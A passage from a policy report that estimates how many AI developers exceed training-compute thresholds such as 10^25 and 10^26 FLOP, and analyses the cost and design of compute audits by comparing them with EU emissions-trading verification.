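| Z.ai, also called Zhipu (China) | GLM-4-Plus: 3.6 × 10^25 | Published | Unlikely | Unknown |
| Mistral (France) | Mistral Large 2: 2.1 × 10^25 | Published | Unlikely | Unknown |
| Aramco (Saudi Arabia) | Metabrain: 1.1 × 10^25 | Published | Unlikely | Yes |
| Inflection (US) | Inflection-2: 1.0 × 10^25 | Published, at the line | Unlikely | Unknown |
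| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: 9.7 × 10^24 | Just below | Unlikely | Unknown |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K2.5: 5.8 × 10^24 | Below | Unlikely | Unknown |

The speculative and inferred cases at 10^26 FLOP are probably correct. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) tracks the computing capacity of five leading developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI (now listed as SpaceXAI). The largest known AI data centre, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100 chips. At half its peak speed, it could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a little over three days (own calculation). Having this capacity doesn't prove that a company has used it to train a single model, but it would be surprising if Anthropic, Google and Meta had all stayed below the threshold.

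Many of the published figures are rough. Where a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI estimates compute from a model's benchmark scores, and in tests this method was off by an average factor of 2.2. It put one Alibaba model at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, wrongly placing it above the EU threshold. The estimate for GPT-4.5 has risen from 6.4 × 10^25 to 3.8 × 10^26, and OpenAI is among the published cases at 10^26 only because of that revision.

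### A range for each threshold

| Threshold | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 9 | 13 | About 20 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 10^26 FLOP and 500 million dollars of revenue | 2 | 5 | 10 |

(The ranges are the author's own.)

At 10^25, the low figure excludes Aramco, Huawei and Inflection, whose compute estimates are within 30% of the threshold, and Alibaba, whose estimate is speculative. The high figure includes the developers of the 22 models that Epoch AI couldn't rule out. At 2.75 models per developer, that would add eight companies, though some of the models come from developers already on the list.

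At a threshold of 10^26 operations, the count rises from two developers to five if Anthropic, Google and Meta are included. Reaching ten would require adding Nvidia, Microsoft, ByteDance, Alibaba and Huawei, all of which are large enough to pay for such a training run. Brookings, an American think tank, says that California's law applies to "only a handful of actors", which fits the middle of this range.

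The revenue test excludes none of these ten developers. California counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates as well as its own, according to National Law Review, so a subsidiary of a large group can meet the threshold even if its own sales are low. Legislators raised the threshold from 100 million to 500 million dollars in response to opposition, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. They also removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Removing the audit requirement mattered far more than raising the threshold, because the companies that probably exceed 10^26 have revenue well above either figure.

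If a regulator applied the same revenue test at 10^25 FLOP, the rules would cover Aramco because of its oil sales but might exempt Mistral, which specialises in AI.

Brookings also reports a concern that companies could stay just under the compute threshold. Whether or not a developer does this deliberately, a regulator could miss a highly capable model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's estimated compute is 3% below the EU threshold, but it scores 149.7 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, almost the same as GPT-5 (150.0), which used nearly seven times as much compute on Epoch AI's estimate (own calculation). Lowering the threshold to 5 × 10^24 FLOP would also cover DeepSeek and Moonshot.

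Lowering the compute threshold to 10^23 FLOP, the level at which the EU usually treats a model as general-purpose, would make this a different kind of policy, since at least 324 models were already above that level in May 2025. Fewer than half of them were notable enough to be in the database used for the forecasts, so nobody has a reliable count of small developers.

### Developers beyond a law's reach

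Kumar and Manning warn that their forecast does not translate directly into the number of models a law covers. The EU would not regulate a model available only in China, for example. Five of the 13 developers with models above 10^25 FLOP are Chinese or Saudi. If none of those five offered its large models in the EU, the AI Act would cover only the other eight.

Companies that modify other developers' models could raise the number, but only if they use enough compute to count as providers themselves. Video models make little difference, because the three on Epoch AI's list come from OpenAI and Google, which have other models above the threshold.

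Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to cover. European companies can use a Chinese open-weight model even if its developer has no office or customers in Europe. A law might formally apply to that developer, but a compute audit requires access to its training records, and a European regulator has little power to make a company in China grant it. American regulators don't have this problem with American open-weight developers such as Meta and Nvidia, because the companies and their data centres remain within reach even after the weights are released.

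At a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, jurisdiction matters less for now, because the five developers that probably exceed it are all American. It would matter more if ByteDance, Alibaba or Huawei crossed it. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A company that kept pace with that trend would go from 2 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in a year, though the late-2025 estimate for Alibaba suggests that not every company has kept pace.

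### How many developers by 2028?

Kumar and Manning forecast 81 models above 10^26 FLOP in 2028. As a rough projection, these would come from 29 developers if each trained 2.75 models on average, or from 13 if the average rose to 6.3, as at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the 2025 list. The same method gives 26 to 60 developers above 10^25 FLOP (own calculations).

The lower end of each range is more likely. The forecast counts all models released so far, so the number of models per developer rises each year even if no company releases them faster. A threshold set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run would cover even fewer developers. If we assume each developer releases two new models a year, 15 new models in a year would come from seven or eight developers.

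### A very small population to regulate

The EU ETS had 8,704 installations in 2024, about 670 times the number of developers above 10^25 FLOP, which was 13 (own calculation). Even 60 developers, the top of the 2028 range, would equal a fifth of the average number of installations per participating country.

With so few developers, the fixed cost of running the program is large for each one. Suppose a regulator spends 5 million dollars a year on a counting standard, staff and secure computers. Spread over the population, this comes to:

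| Population | Cost for each (dollars) |
|---|---|
| 8,704 installations | 574 |
| 13 developers | 385,000 |
| 5 developers | 1,000,000 |

The budget is illustrative, and the calculations are the author's own. At the computing prices assumed earlier, a million dollars is about 0.9% of the cost of one run of 10^26 FLOP. For a developer just above 10^25 FLOP, its 385,000 dollars would be 3.4% of the cost of a single run. The cost would multiply if California, New York, Illinois and the EU each built a separate program to check largely the same companies.

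Some small countries in the EU ETS have no verifiers of their own and use ones accredited by other countries. National bodies in 23 countries had accredited 94 verifiers for installations in 2024, according to the European Commission. Cyprus, Iceland, Ireland, Lithuania, Luxembourg and Malta reported none. A state with five developers to audit could likewise accept auditors approved elsewhere, as long as the states agreed on what counts as training compute.

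The number of auditors should not be a serious constraint. If each of the 48 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2028 took 1,000 hours to check, the work would occupy about 30 people full-time (own calculation, assuming 1,600 hours a year each). But they would need to understand both AI training and auditing, and many people who know how large training runs work are employed by the companies they would check.

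Independence is a bigger concern, because an auditor with few clients has a strong reason to avoid upsetting them. The average EU ETS verifier has about 93 installations, so losing one would reduce its work by roughly 1%. If three auditors shared five developers, losing one client would reduce an auditor's work by 60% on average (own calculations).

Regulators would also find it harder to discipline auditors. In 2024, countries in the EU ETS reported 45 complaints about verifiers, and Romania suspended one verifier, but operators could turn to dozens of others. With only three compute auditors, a suspension might leave a developer unable to get its audit done on time, so the regulator would hesitate to suspend one.

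A small public team would avoid both problems, because its income would not depend on the developers and the regulator could replace individual staff. The EPA already checks thousands of emissions reports this way. Government salaries would make hiring difficult, but a team for five to 13 developers needs only a few specialists, and several jurisdictions could share them.

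## How audit burden could scale with model size

A regulator with five to 13 developers to check can examine each one closely. The cost of an audit to a developer depends more on how many models, computing clusters and training stages the auditor has to examine than on how many FLOP were used to train the models. An audit can therefore be a noticeable expense relative to the cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run, even if it would be trivial relative to that of a 10^27 FLOP run.

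### What a compute auditor would do

The auditor first defines the run by deciding which computing to include in the total. The European Commission expects developers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes an itemised report that justifies every estimate and exclusion. Such a report would save an auditor a lot of time, because checking a list is easier than reconstructing one from engineers' memories.

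Experts disagree about which compute to count. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, recommended counting only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, because companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly. The EU also counts the later stages. Casper and colleagues would add the compute for a larger "teacher" model that a smaller one learns to imitate, but would exclude compute used only to make a model safer.

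In an example invented for this report, pre-training takes 8 × 10^25 FLOP, later training 1.5 × 10^25 and a teacher model 4 × 10^25. The total is 8 × 10^25 on Heim's count, 9.5 × 10^25 on the EU's and 1.35 × 10^26 on Casper and colleagues'. Only the last exceeds a threshold of 10^26. Checking can't settle this kind of difference, so the rule has to specify which computation counts. Erben and colleagues, a group that includes Heim, later favoured counting all computation that directly updates the model's parameters, with specific exceptions.

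The next task is to check how many chips ran, for how long and how hard. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe how this could work for cloud companies:

1. The cloud company gathers its logs of which chips each customer used, its bills and any data on utilisation (the share of the chips' peak speed that a job achieves) or power draw.
2. It calculates each customer's FLOP with the hardware formula in the EU guidelines.
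3. It adds up the customer's jobs and compares the total with the chip-hours it billed.
4. Twice a year, it sends the results to the US Bureau of Industry and Security or to an accredited auditor.

They designed these steps to enforce export controls, but an auditor could follow the same steps with a developer's own logs.

Avellar and Grunewald would allow a default value where nobody has measured utilisation, but a default is risky near a threshold. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pre-training on a Chinese-market version of the H100. At those rates, 100 million chip-hours could amount to between 5.3 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP (own calculation), so nobody could tell from the bill alone whether such a run passed 10^26.

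Auditors could also check the declared chip-hours against metered electricity use. Epoch AI estimates the energy used to train Grok 4 by taking an H100's maximum draw of 700 watts, adding other hardware and cooling, and assuming that the average draw was three-quarters of the peak. This gives about 1.3 kilowatt-hours for each hour of H100 time (own calculation). At that rate, a developer that declares 100 million hours should have used about 130 gigawatt-hours. If the data centre used 200 gigawatt-hours, the auditor would ask what the other 70 were for. They may well have gone to other jobs, since most data centres run several at once.

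Finally, the auditor needs access to people and systems, and sometimes to the building. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes physical inspection as usable now but labour-intensive, and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Avellar and Grunewald would reserve it for high-risk cases. Inspectors can also be deceived. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors alleged that men linked to the server maker Super Micro had shown inspectors non-working replicas with serial-number stickers, while the real servers had gone to China. Inspectors therefore have to count the machines and test whether they work.

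### Checking a figure or ruling out hidden runs

All of this checks a figure that the developer has declared. Showing that the developer has declared every large run is much harder.

One approach is compute accounting, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) defines as measuring all the AI computing someone uses and confirming that declared uses explain most of it. If a data centre could have performed 10^27 FLOP in a year and the auditor can account for 9.5 × 10^26, the remaining 5 × 10^25 is too little for a secret run of 10^26. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that chips issue a verifiable receipt for each job, so that a developer could prove that its declared jobs account for most of its computing without revealing what they were. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests re-running a sample of the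 declared work and estimates that such accounting could be ready in less than a year.

Ruling out hidden training runs would take considerable extra work because released models account for only a small part of developers' computing. Denain and Wu found that final training runs made up about 10% of spending on computing for research and development (R&D) at OpenAI, 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, another Chinese developer. To rule out a hidden run, an auditor would have to examine four to ten times as much computing, measured by spending, as it would to check the released models (own calculation). The auditor would also have to check the chips that answer users' questions.

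A first compute audit should probably check the runs a developer declares, and look for hidden ones only if the developer's computing capacity is much larger than its declared work requires.

### Which costs are fixed

| Task | What the cost depends on |
|---|---|
| Learning the developer's record-keeping and testing its controls | Developer |
| Agreeing on confidentiality and secure access | Developer |
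| Defining the run and checking exclusions | Model |
| Comparing the total with the model's parameters and training data | Model |
| Checking chip-hours and utilisation | Cluster and training stage |
| Reconciling with cloud bills or electricity use | Cluster |
| Visiting the data centre, if necessary | Cluster |

The right-hand column does not include the number of FLOP, because software adds up the log whether it covers 10,000 chips or 100,000. Size matters indirectly, as it does for factories, because a bigger run is more likely to use several data centres and go through more stages.

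With hours as the unit, a rough formula is

audit hours = 500 + 200 × models + 100 × clusters + 50 × stages

A stage here is any separately logged part of the work, such as pre-training or generating synthetic data. The four numbers are assumptions, since nobody has published a breakdown for a compute audit. For one model trained in two stages on two clusters, the formula gives 1,000 hours, or $300,000 at an assumed $300 an hour. If the developer trained its next model on ten times as many chips in the same two places, the audit would cost about the same.

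### What published audit prices suggest

The nearest published prices are for safety audits. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define four "AI Assurance Levels", which rise with how much an auditor can see and how little it has to take on trust. The levels differ sharply in the evidence on compute:

| Level | Typical length | Evidence on training and compute | Estimated price (dollars) |
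|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | The company's own statements about training | 300,000 to 600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Records of how the company allocated its compute, and samples of training logs | About 1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | Detailed compute accounting with cryptographic proof of where the data came from | Several million a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware tests and short-notice inspections | Several million a year |

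Brundage and colleagues describe these prices as loose estimates with very high uncertainty. The prices also cover far more than compute, including tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks and, from level 2, interviews across the company. A compute-only audit at the same level should be cheaper.

An auditor at assurance level 2 can inspect the records behind a declared figure but can't detect undisclosed training runs. A level 3 auditor can find most large undisclosed runs if the compute accounting is good enough. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. The assumed cost of $300,000 is at the bottom of the published range. That seems reasonable for a narrow check of a declared figure, but it would not pay for proof that a developer had hidden nothing.

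By the formula above, 16 full-time auditors could cover all 13 developers above 10^25 FLOP, even if each developer had three models, four clusters and nine training stages (own calculation). Apollo Research, a safety-testing organisation, has roughly that many staff. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on independent safety assessment of frontier AI.

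### The audit as a share of training cost

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million hours of H100 time and cost 490 million dollars to train. With about 5 × 10^26 FLOP of training compute, that is 98 million dollars for every 10^26 FLOP. If cost rises in proportion to compute, the audit takes up the following share (own calculations):

| Training compute (FLOP) | Training cost (dollars) | Audit at 30,000 dollars | Audit at 300,000 dollars | Audit at 3 million dollars |
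|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 9.8 million | 0.3% | 3.1% | 31% |
| 10^26 | 98 million | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3.1% |
| 10^27 | 980 million | 0.003% | 0.03% | 0.3% |

The audit costs are assumptions. The middle estimate comes from the formula above, and the others are ten times lower and higher. At 10^26 FLOP and above, even the most expensive audit costs only about 3% as much as training. At 10^25, the same audit would cost almost a third as much as training, so a regulator shouldn't demand the deepest checks at that scale without a specific reason.

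Training may well cost more than the table assumes. Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4 imply that its chips achieved about 57% of their usual peak speed (own calculation), which is high. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35%. At those speeds and a price of 1.50 to 3 dollars per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost 120 to 560 million dollars, and the 300,000-dollar audit would cost 0.05% to 0.25% of that (own calculations).

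The final run is also only part of a developer's spending. MiniMax spent 141 million dollars on computing for R&D in the year to September 2025, and OpenAI spent about 5 billion in 2024. A 300,000-dollar audit would be 0.2% of MiniMax's spending and 0.006% of OpenAI's (own calculations). MiniMax's relative burden would be 35 times heavier, which resembles the gap between small and large emitters, but it could still easily afford the audit.

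Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) warn in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that auditing how companies train their models would impose a substantial compliance burden. A narrow compute audit seems unlikely to impose a substantial financial burden. The engineers' time could matter more, and so could the risk of exposing trade secrets, which these calculations leave out.

### A burden proportional to compute

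A regulator could charge each developer a fixed percentage of its training cost. At 0.3%, a developer would pay about $29,000 for a run of 10^25 FLOP, $294,000 for 10^26 and $2.9 million for 10^27. Every developer would bear the same relative burden, unlike under a flat audit fee or most emissions rules.

Audit work doesn't grow in proportion to the size of the run. The 29,000 dollars would buy about 98 hours, not enough to learn how the developer keeps its records. The 2.9 million dollars would buy about 9,800 hours, far more than anyone needs to check one total. If auditors had to spend in proportion to run size, they would do a poor job on small runs and waste time on large ones.

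A levy solves this because developers would pay into a common fund in proportion to compute, and the regulator would send auditors where it needed them. German companies paid a similar fee on each emissions allowance. Brundage and colleagues mention industry levies and regulator-run funds as ways to stop auditors from depending on the companies they check, but don't recommend a particular model because there is little evidence on which works best.

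A levy would give developers a small reason to understate their compute. If the levy were 0.3% of training cost, avoiding it would rarely be worth the risk of a penalty.

### Simplified reports below a threshold

Compute audits could be tiered, following the EU's rules for low-emission installations. Developers between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP could certify their own itemised estimate, as small British emitters do, and auditors would check one in four each year. Developers above 10^26 FLOP would have a full audit every year. Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for safety audits, with level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

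Tiers work best when they spare many small companies a cost that is large for them. The EU ETS has 4,872 low-emission installations, whereas only about eight developers fall between the two compute thresholds. If a full audit of each developer would cost 270,000 dollars, auditing only one in four would save the industry about 1.6 million dollars a year (own calculation), which is useful but not a decisive reason to adopt tiers.

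The main objection is that developers just below the audit threshold would check their own compute, even though they have the most to gain from reporting a low figure. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect companies to exploit unclear definitions to keep their models just under compute thresholds. Developers would have little reason to avoid the audit itself, which would cost about 0.3% as much as a training run at 10^26 FLOP, but they would be tempted to avoid the safety duties that begin at the same threshold. A regulator could reduce this temptation by starting full compute audits well below the level at which those duties apply, for example at 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

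### Effort concentrated near the threshold

At a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the EU's 30% margin of error has these effects (own calculations):

| Reported estimate (FLOP) | True value with a 30% error | Could the model be on the other side of 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^25 | 1.4 to 2.6 × 10^25 | No |
| 8 × 10^25 | 5.6 × 10^25 to 1.04 × 10^26 | Yes |
| 5 × 10^26 | 3.5 to 6.5 × 10^26 | No |

If a compute estimate has a relative error of up to e, an auditor can't tell whether a model is above or below a threshold T when the estimate falls between T/(1 + e) and T/(1 − e). For a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and an error of 30%, this range runs from 7.7 × 10^25 to 1.43 × 10^26 FLOP. If the auditor measures utilisation and cuts the error to 10%, the range shrinks to between 9.1 × 10^25 and 1.11 × 10^26 FLOP, and a model estimated at 8 × 10^25 FLOP is clearly below the threshold.

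An auditor could therefore check every estimate quickly first, then do the time-consuming work only for models in the doubtful range, where it is most likely to change a decision.

However, the level of scrutiny depends on a figure the developer reports. A company that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and reported 5 × 10^25 would fall outside the doubtful range and get only the quick check. The 30% margin allows for imprecise measurement, but not for an omitted training stage or a deliberately false report. A regulator using this design would also need random full audits, or figures from someone other than the developer.

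The extra precision also does little for safety. A model trained with 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP is no more dangerous than one trained with 9.9 × 10^25. Heim argues that exact accuracy is not critical because training compute grows by orders of magnitude. Careful measurement near the threshold mainly ensures that the law treats competitors equally, which has some value but probably doesn't justify months of an expert's time.

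### One audit per developer

A regulator could audit each developer once a year, covering everything it trained, instead of auditing each model separately. For a developer with three models, four clusters and nine training stages, one audit would take 1,950 hours, while three separate audits would take 2,950 because each auditor would have to learn the same record-keeping and arrange the same access (own calculation). The single audit would save about a third of the work, and more if separate auditors would also have checked the same clusters.

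Auditing the whole company also avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. Casper and colleagues point out that two models may differ only by a little fine-tuning, and suggest that policymakers might regulate developers or families of models instead. The auditor can also compare the total capacity of the company's clusters with the sum of its declared work, which is impossible when auditing a single model.

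Ball and Ramakrishnan would go further and use a developer's size to decide who is regulated at all. As an illustration, they suggest covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year developing advanced general-purpose AI. This threshold would be easy to check and spare start-ups. They argue that important risks, such as the theft of a valuable training method, come from how a company operates rather than from any single model.

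A spending threshold can miss capable developers, though. Z.ai spent 216 million dollars on computing for R&D in the year to June 2025. It would have been exempt unless it spent nearly 800 million more on staff and other research, yet Epoch AI estimates that one of its models is well above the EU's compute threshold. It is better to use compute to determine which developers need an audit, and then audit each developer as a whole.

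Timing is a more serious problem, because a developer could train and release a model just after its annual audit, leaving the figure unchecked for almost a year. Brundage and colleagues warn that findings about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommend extra reviews when a company releases a model or has a serious incident. For compute, a short notice for each new model, like the EU's, would be enough to show whether the auditor needs to return early.

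One audit per developer is the best of the four designs to build on because it removes duplicated work and still checks every developer. The auditor could then spend more time on models near the threshold, and a levy could pay for the audits. Tiers would be worth adding if the number of developers grew to several hundred.

### Collecting figures from cloud providers

Cloud companies could report on their customers, much as fuel suppliers pay carbon taxes on behalf of theirs. This would suit MiniMax, which uses only cloud services for its R&D computing, and Z.ai, which appears to rely mainly on them.

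A fuel supplier's sales give a good estimate of emissions because customers burn nearly everything they buy. A cloud bill is a much less reliable guide to the size of a training run because it also covers experiments, failed attempts and answering users, and the cloud company can't easily tell these uses apart. If final training runs take up 10% of a customer's computing, a bill for 5 × 10^26 FLOP could come from a developer whose largest model took no more than 5 × 10^25.

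The cloud bill still sets an upper limit on how much compute the customer could have used for training. A customer that used 6 × 10^25 FLOP in total can't have trained a 10^26 FLOP model on those chips. The regulator could therefore use cloud reports to exempt small developers without requiring any paperwork from them, and ask for an explanation only when the total passed the threshold.

For this to work, someone has to add up each customer's use across providers and over time, because a run could span two half-yearly reports. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies share information, as banks do to detect fraud. Heim considers splitting a run impractical. He expects each new generation of models to need about ten times as much compute as the last, so a developer would need more than ten providers to keep its use at each one below a threshold set just above current models. His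 argument is convincing for a big jump in size but not for a model slightly above the threshold. For example, a developer could divide a run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP between two providers, although training across distant data centres is slower and harder.

Cloud reports would also miss companies that train models on their own hardware, such as xAI, which trained Grok 4 on its Colossus supercomputer. As of July 2026, American export rules did not directly regulate cloud access, according to Avellar and Grunewald, and Congress was still considering a bill that would allow it. Cloud reporting would work best for clearing small developers, with direct audits for the largest ones.

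### Where the comparison with emissions breaks down

When a carbon market leaves out small emitters, the regulator knows roughly what share of emissions it leaves uncovered. The sites excluded from the EU ETS produce about 0.3% of emissions, and each tonne does the same harm.

A regulator could calculate the share of training compute that an exemption leaves out, but not the share of the danger. Ten models of 10^25 FLOP use as much compute as one model of 10^26. If the ability to help someone build a weapon appears only above 5 × 10^25 FLOP, exempting all ten would not exempt any model with that ability. But if one of the ten was trained mainly on biological data, it could be more dangerous than the large model. President Biden's 2023 executive order accounted for this by setting a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, a thousand times below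 its general threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dozens or hundreds of small models working together may be as dangerous as one large model.

An exemption for small models therefore needs a different justification from the 99% coverage target for importers. The regulator has to test whether models below the threshold are harmless, since it can't infer this from their share of compute.

Emissions also have a price, which the EU's unreasonable-costs test uses to value a better meter. Nobody pays for a FLOP in this way, and the rental price of a chip measures what computing costs the developer, not what it might cost society. A compute regulator could use a different formula:

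value of a better estimate = chance that it changes the model's legal duties × benefit of applying the right duties

Suppose, for illustration, that a more precise audit of a model near the threshold has a 20% chance of changing the model's duties, and that applying the right duties is worth 2 million dollars. The audit is then worth up to 400,000 dollars. For a model at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the chance is close to zero, and so is the audit's value. The formula supports concentrating audits on doubtful cases, but the regulator has to choose the 2 million dollar figure itself, and a company could dispute that figure far more easily than the price of an emissions allowance.

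A tonne of CO2 will warm the planet as much in 2030 as it does now, but developers keep getting more from each FLOP as algorithms improve. Epoch AI estimates that the techniques behind reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, allowed developers to reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. A developer could then match an older model of 10^26 FLOP with one of roughly 10^25. The new model would fall below a threshold of 10^26, and a 300,000-dollar audit would equal 3.1% of its training cost, compared with 0.3% for the older model. Algorithmic progress therefore makes a fixed threshold less effective and makes it relatively more expensive to audit the models that fall below it.

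Total development costs don't necessarily fall by as much, because the companies now spend more on experiments. This is another reason to look at the whole developer.

### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept much of this criticism. Like Pistillo and colleagues, they see a threshold as a filter and think that what happens next should depend on tests of the model itself. Heim compares the threshold to the weight limits used to classify cars, which are imperfect measures of danger but can be applied cheaply and in advance.

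Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written after California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, argues mainly that without a filter such as compute, regulators would have to test every new model for dangerous abilities. This would burden start-ups most and produce thousands of evaluations of obviously harmless models. Other filters, such as the number of users, become available only after release. The argument is a good response to proposals to replace compute with direct tests. It is weaker against Ball and Ramakrishnan, whose spending threshold would also spare start-ups and could also be applied before release.

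Heim replies that the threshold doesn't automatically have to fall when algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same capabilities with less compute. The pace of progress sets an upper limit on how fast the threshold would need to fall to keep covering those capabilities. Society may learn to cope with a given capability, or experiments may show that it does little harm, in which case the threshold could rise. This is reasonable as long as somebody checks for such changes, since a regulator could also leave the threshold unchanged out of inertia, without any evidence that it is still appropriate.

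To avoid the problem, Erben and colleagues recommend using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, rather than tracking a fixed level of ability. An audit programme could plan its staffing around that number, but it would drop older models and miss efficient new ones, even if their abilities were dangerous.

The weakest part of the defence is the assumption that the most capable models took the most compute to train. Transformer wrote that this had consistently been true of language models. Less than a year later, OpenAI released GPT-5, which Epoch AI thinks used far less compute than GPT-4.5. Transformer had anticipated this problem and suggested also covering any model that performs as well as those above the threshold.

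That addition would catch efficient models, but it requires someone to test models below the threshold, an expense the filter was meant to avoid. To keep the cost down, a regulator could test a small sample, such as five models a year from just below the threshold, and compare their abilities with those of models above it. If several did as well, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro did on Epoch AI's index with just under 10^25 FLOP, the regulator would know that the threshold was too high.
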